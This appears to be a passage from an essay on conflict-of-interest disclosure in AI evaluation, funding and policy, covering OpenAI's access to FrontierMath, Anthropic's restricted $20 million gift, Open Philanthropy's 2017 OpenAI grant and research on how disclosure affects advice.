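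The missing information about access mattered more to people who read the o3 score. OpenAI owned the 300 problems and could see all the solutions except those for a planned holdout set of 50, for which it would get only the questions. Epoch could test any company's model and publish the result, but it couldn't share the problems with OpenAI's rivals without written permission.

Besiroglu said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train models on the problems. Even if OpenAI kept that promise, it could have used the problems to compare versions of a model during development, which would also tend to raise the final score. An OpenAI employee denied that the company had used the data to guide o3's development. There is no evidence that OpenAI cheated, but readers in December 2024 didn't know they had a reason to ask whether it had.

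The holdout set was a sensible but limited remedy. If a model solves about a quarter of 50 problems, its true success rate could plausibly be from 15% to 38%. The holdout could therefore expose a model that had memorised the answers to the other problems and failed on new ones, but it is probably too small to detect an advantage of a few percentage points.

Epoch AI has since improved its disclosure a good deal. Its director promised in June 2025 that it wouldn't release another benchmark without naming the funders. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* states that OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it. Epoch AI also discloses that it invests some of its money in AI and semiconductor stocks, which many organisations would leave out.

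Epoch's list of funders still omits the amounts of all its company contracts, though it gives those of nearly all the large donations, so a reader can't tell how much Epoch depends on OpenAI. The contracts include a "FrontierMath Data Audit" for OpenAI in 2026, the year Epoch corrected errors in 42% of the problems. The list has no description of what the audit covered. If the audit led to the corrections, a company whose models Epoch scores on the benchmark also helped decide which answers were wrong. That could be reasonable, since OpenAI has access to the problems and a strong interest in finding mistakes, but Epoch should disclose it next to the scores.

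### Anthropic's gift to Public First Action

Early in 2026 Anthropic announced that it had given $20 million to Public First Action. Bloomberg, The Washington Post and others reported or implied that the money would help elect candidates who favoured AI safeguards. In April an Anthropic spokesperson told Transformer that the company had "restricted its donation from being used to influence federal elections" (*Anthropic's donations can't be used to influence elections*). Transformer had made the same mistake in its earlier coverage, and learned of the restriction only because it asked whether the gift complied with a law that bars government contractors from making political contributions.

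This restriction limited what Anthropic's money could do, so hiding it made Anthropic and Public First Action look more powerful than they were. People usually worry about the opposite, that hidden restrictions might give a donor more influence than the public knows about. Public First Action appeared to be a credible rival to Leading the Future, a group that supports candidates who want weaker AI rules and that claimed to have raised $125 million. Transformer points out that this reputation could have attracted other donors and reassured politicians who wanted to back stronger rules. A donor who gave $100,000 to add to Anthropic's election money would have been misled, because there was no such money.

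It is less clear how much the restriction reduced election spending. Public First Action is a type of nonprofit that can spend money on elections as long as this isn't its main activity, which people usually take to mean less than half of its spending. Its leader, Brad Carson, had said it had raised nearly $50 million. If all of that belonged to the nonprofit, it could spend up to about $25 million on elections and would have about $30 million from other donors to cover it, so Anthropic's restriction would have changed nothing. If the nonprofit had raised only $30 million, the restriction would have lowered its limit from about $15 million to $10 million. Public First Action didn't say whether Carson's figure included its affiliated political committees, so outsiders couldn't tell which case was closer to the truth.

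The words "influence federal elections" are also ambiguous. Public First Action ran an advertisement that said New Jersey "needs leaders like Congressman Josh Gottheimer" and asked people to call him about AI safeguards. The advertisement doesn't necessarily count as political activity under tax rules, because it doesn't tell anyone how to vote. A useful disclosure would have quoted the restriction and made clear whether it allowed such advertisements. Neither Anthropic nor Public First Action has an obvious excuse for leaving that out, since the announcement had already named the donor and the amount.

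### Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant to OpenAI

*OpenAI General Support* (2017), Open Philanthropy's page about its $30 million grant to OpenAI, discloses several personal ties. It says that Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's executive director, would join OpenAI's board. A section on relationships near the end states that Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, two OpenAI researchers who also advised Open Philanthropy, "live in the same house as Holden" and that "Holden is engaged to Dario's sister Daniela." The page also says that OpenAI's staff reviewed it before publication.

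This disclosure was unusually candid, and it let outsiders question the grant knowing the facts. But it didn't describe anything Open Philanthropy had done to reduce the conflict. The page doesn't say whether Karnofsky stood aside from the decision, or whether anyone without such ties assessed the grant.

The disclosure also appeared far from the argument it affected. Earlier on the page, Open Philanthropy named OpenAI and DeepMind as the organisations that best fitted its criteria, "based in large part on the views of our technical advisors". Two of those advisers worked at OpenAI. Their views may not have influenced the choice, but readers had to connect two distant passages to see that they might have. The page also presented existing informal relationships between Open Philanthropy and OpenAI as an advantage because they would help communication. They may have done so, which is a reason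 to describe the relationships where the argument relies on them.

Disclosures also go out of date. The Amodei siblings left OpenAI in late 2020 and helped found Anthropic. Karnofsky married Daniela Amodei, now Anthropic's president, and joined the company in January 2025 (Mathews and Goldman, 2025, *Anthropic hired president Daniela Amodei’s husband*). Anthropic hadn't announced the appointment, though Karnofsky had updated his LinkedIn profile. Christiano joined the OpenAI Foundation's board in 2026. A page written in March 2017 is therefore little help to readers who want to understand these people's current interests.

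In August 2017, five months after publishing the page, Open Philanthropy generally stopped publishing staff relationships, according to its *Relationship Disclosure Policy*. It also removed most of its earlier disclosures. It had decided that some of them invaded the privacy of staff and grantees for little benefit. Staff must still disclose relationships internally before anyone approves a grant.

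Coefficient Giving's current *Conflict of Interest Policy* is stricter about what happens after disclosure. It requires grant investigators to keep a list of relevant relationships and financial interests and update it at least once a year. The legal team can then recommend telling the other approvers, bringing in an independent reviewer or removing the investigator from the grant. Staff also can't trade shares in companies on a restricted list. The public summary covers staff but doesn't address conflicts that arise from a main donor's investments.

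GiveWell, which Karnofsky also co-founded, publishes much more. Its *Relationship Disclosures* (2013, last updated May 2025) names staff, board members and advisers with ties to grantees. For example, Daniela Amodei sits on GiveWell's board, and the heads of two GiveWell grantees sat on Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. GiveWell says Amodei recuses herself from board decisions about those two people and their organisations.

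Private disclosure may give decision-makers better information. An investigator might tell a lawyer about a new romance but, if disclosure were public, leave it out or avoid the field altogether. But outsiders have to trust that a private process works. A funder could largely address both concerns by publishing the kind of tie and how it responded, without names, such as "the investigator has a close friend at this organisation, so a second person assessed the grant".

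### Company ties in a policy article

Undisclosed ties can matter even when nobody paid for the work. Seventeen researchers argued in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (2024) that governments should have strong evidence of risk before adopting policies that commit them heavily. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) found that five of the 17 had industry ties that the article didn't list. One was Meta's vice president of AI research, and the others had co-founded companies including World Labs, Databricks and Together.ai.

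A disclaimer added to the article in October 2024 said that several authors had "unlisted affiliations" and were giving their personal views. It didn't name those authors or the companies. A legislator who read it would know there was some conflict, but not whether it involved a start-up that new rules might barely affect or one of the largest AI developers.

Casper and colleagues disagree with the article's position, so they had a reason to look for faults in it, but anyone can check the affiliations. The ties don't make the article's argument wrong, and 12 other people also signed the article. Someone who co-founds an AI company may oppose early regulation because of the company, or may have founded it because they already thought AI was fairly safe. Readers can consider both explanations only if they know about the company.

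### What medicine requires

Many medical journals ask authors to complete a standard form from the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors. Authors use it to disclose who supported the work and any grants, consulting fees, shares or other interests from the previous three years. The five people who wrote the policy article would have had to name their companies on such a form.

In the US, drug and device companies must also report payments to doctors, including some as small as about $10, and the government publishes them in a searchable database called Open Payments. Because the payer reports the money, a journal can check a doctor's disclosure form against the company's record.

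| | Journal form | Open Payments |
|---|---|---|
| Who reports | The author | The company |
| When | Before publication | Once a year |
| What it can miss | Anything the author leaves out | Family ties, and money from people rather than companies |

An AI version of Open Payments could require large developers to report what they give to evaluators, academics and advocacy groups, including free computing, and any restrictions they attach. It would have shown the restriction on Anthropic's $20 million. But it would be too slow for some purposes. Open Payments publishes each year's payments by the following June, so OpenAI's 2024 payments for FrontierMath would have appeared about six months after Epoch disclosed them. It would also leave out personal gifts from founders and staff, and household ties like Karnofsky's.

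People don't necessarily use disclosed information. Only 8% of participants in one study could find their own doctor on a website that republishes the payments data. In *Effect of revealing authors' conflicts of interests in peer review*, John, Loewenstein and colleagues (2019) randomly chose whether expert reviewers at an emergency medicine journal would see authors' disclosure forms. The trial covered 838 reviewers and 1,480 manuscripts, and seeing the forms made no detectable difference to how the reviewers rated the papers. The reviewers may have judged correctly that the conflicts hadn't affected the work, or they may not have known what to do with the information.

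### When disclosure makes advice worse

Disclosure can also change how the discloser behaves. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) asked students to estimate the value of coins in a jar, with advice from other students who had better information. The study had 146 participants, according to *COI disclosure not a surefire remedy*. Estimators earned more for accurate guesses, but some advisers earned more when the estimator guessed too high. In some of those pairs, the estimator knew about the adviser's incentive.

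Advisers exaggerated more when the estimators knew about the conflict, and the estimators didn't discount the advice enough to make up for it. Suppose a jar holds $15. Without disclosure, an adviser might suggest $20 and the estimator might guess $18. With disclosure, the adviser might suggest $25, and an estimator who subtracted $5 instead of $2 would guess $20, which is further from the true amount.

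*The Limits of Transparency* (Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, 2011) describes a second set of experiments, which used house prices and found much the same. Some advisers seemed to exaggerate because they expected people to discount what they said, though a smaller group toned down their advice. Participants also thought misleading advice was less unethical if a disclosure came first. In a separate experiment, advisers could earn a prize by recommending the worse of two lotteries. The share of people who followed that bad advice rose from 52% when they didn't know about the prize to 81% when the adviser told them. Those who were told trusted the advice less but felt awkward about rejecting it. The effect was much smaller when the disclosure came privately from someone else.

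Sunita Sah, who worked on the lottery experiments, later repeated the main house-price study. Advisers again gave more biased advice after disclosure, but she found little or no sign that disclosure changed the estimators' guesses, so the finding about advisers is better supported than the one about estimators. When she combined her results with the original study's, estimators were still financially worse off with disclosure.

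In other experiments, though, disclosure improved advice. Sah and Feiler (2020) cite three such studies in *The Disclosure Penalty and the Altruistic Signal*. Two things that seem to help are letting people punish biased advisers and giving them many rounds of feedback. But Deck and Tracy, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, gave advisers in a coin-jar experiment a reputation to protect and concluded that mandatory disclosure can still make matters worse. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, argue that the positive results often come from experiments in which it is unrealistically obvious that the adviser is lying. Cain was defending his own earlier findings, but the objection is good because bias in real advice is usually hard to see.

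None of these experiments closely resembles an AI evaluation. The advisers were paid directly for inflating a number, while an evaluator's fee shouldn't depend on its findings. Other researchers can sometimes repeat an evaluator's tests, and people reading a report don't have to reject anyone's advice in person. The greater risk is probably that evaluators who have disclosed a developer's funding will worry less about reaching a generous conclusion, because disclosure feels like permission.

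Loewenstein and colleagues report that people gave less weight to conflicted advice when they also received unconflicted advice, but only if the labels were clear, the bias was obvious and both pieces of advice arrived together. A developer-funded evaluation is therefore easiest to judge next to one that the developer didn't fund.

Disclosure rules may do more good before anyone signs a contract. If Epoch had known in 2024 that it would have to disclose OpenAI's access to the solutions when it published the benchmark, it would have had a strong reason to ask for different terms. The same pressure can encourage evasion. Cain warns in his doctoral dissertation, *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, that people will go to some expense to avoid the technical conditions that trigger disclosure. Epoch may leave engagements under $30,000 off its list. A company could stay off such a list by splitting a $100,000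 contract into four of $25,000, so a threshold should apply to the total one payer gives in a year.
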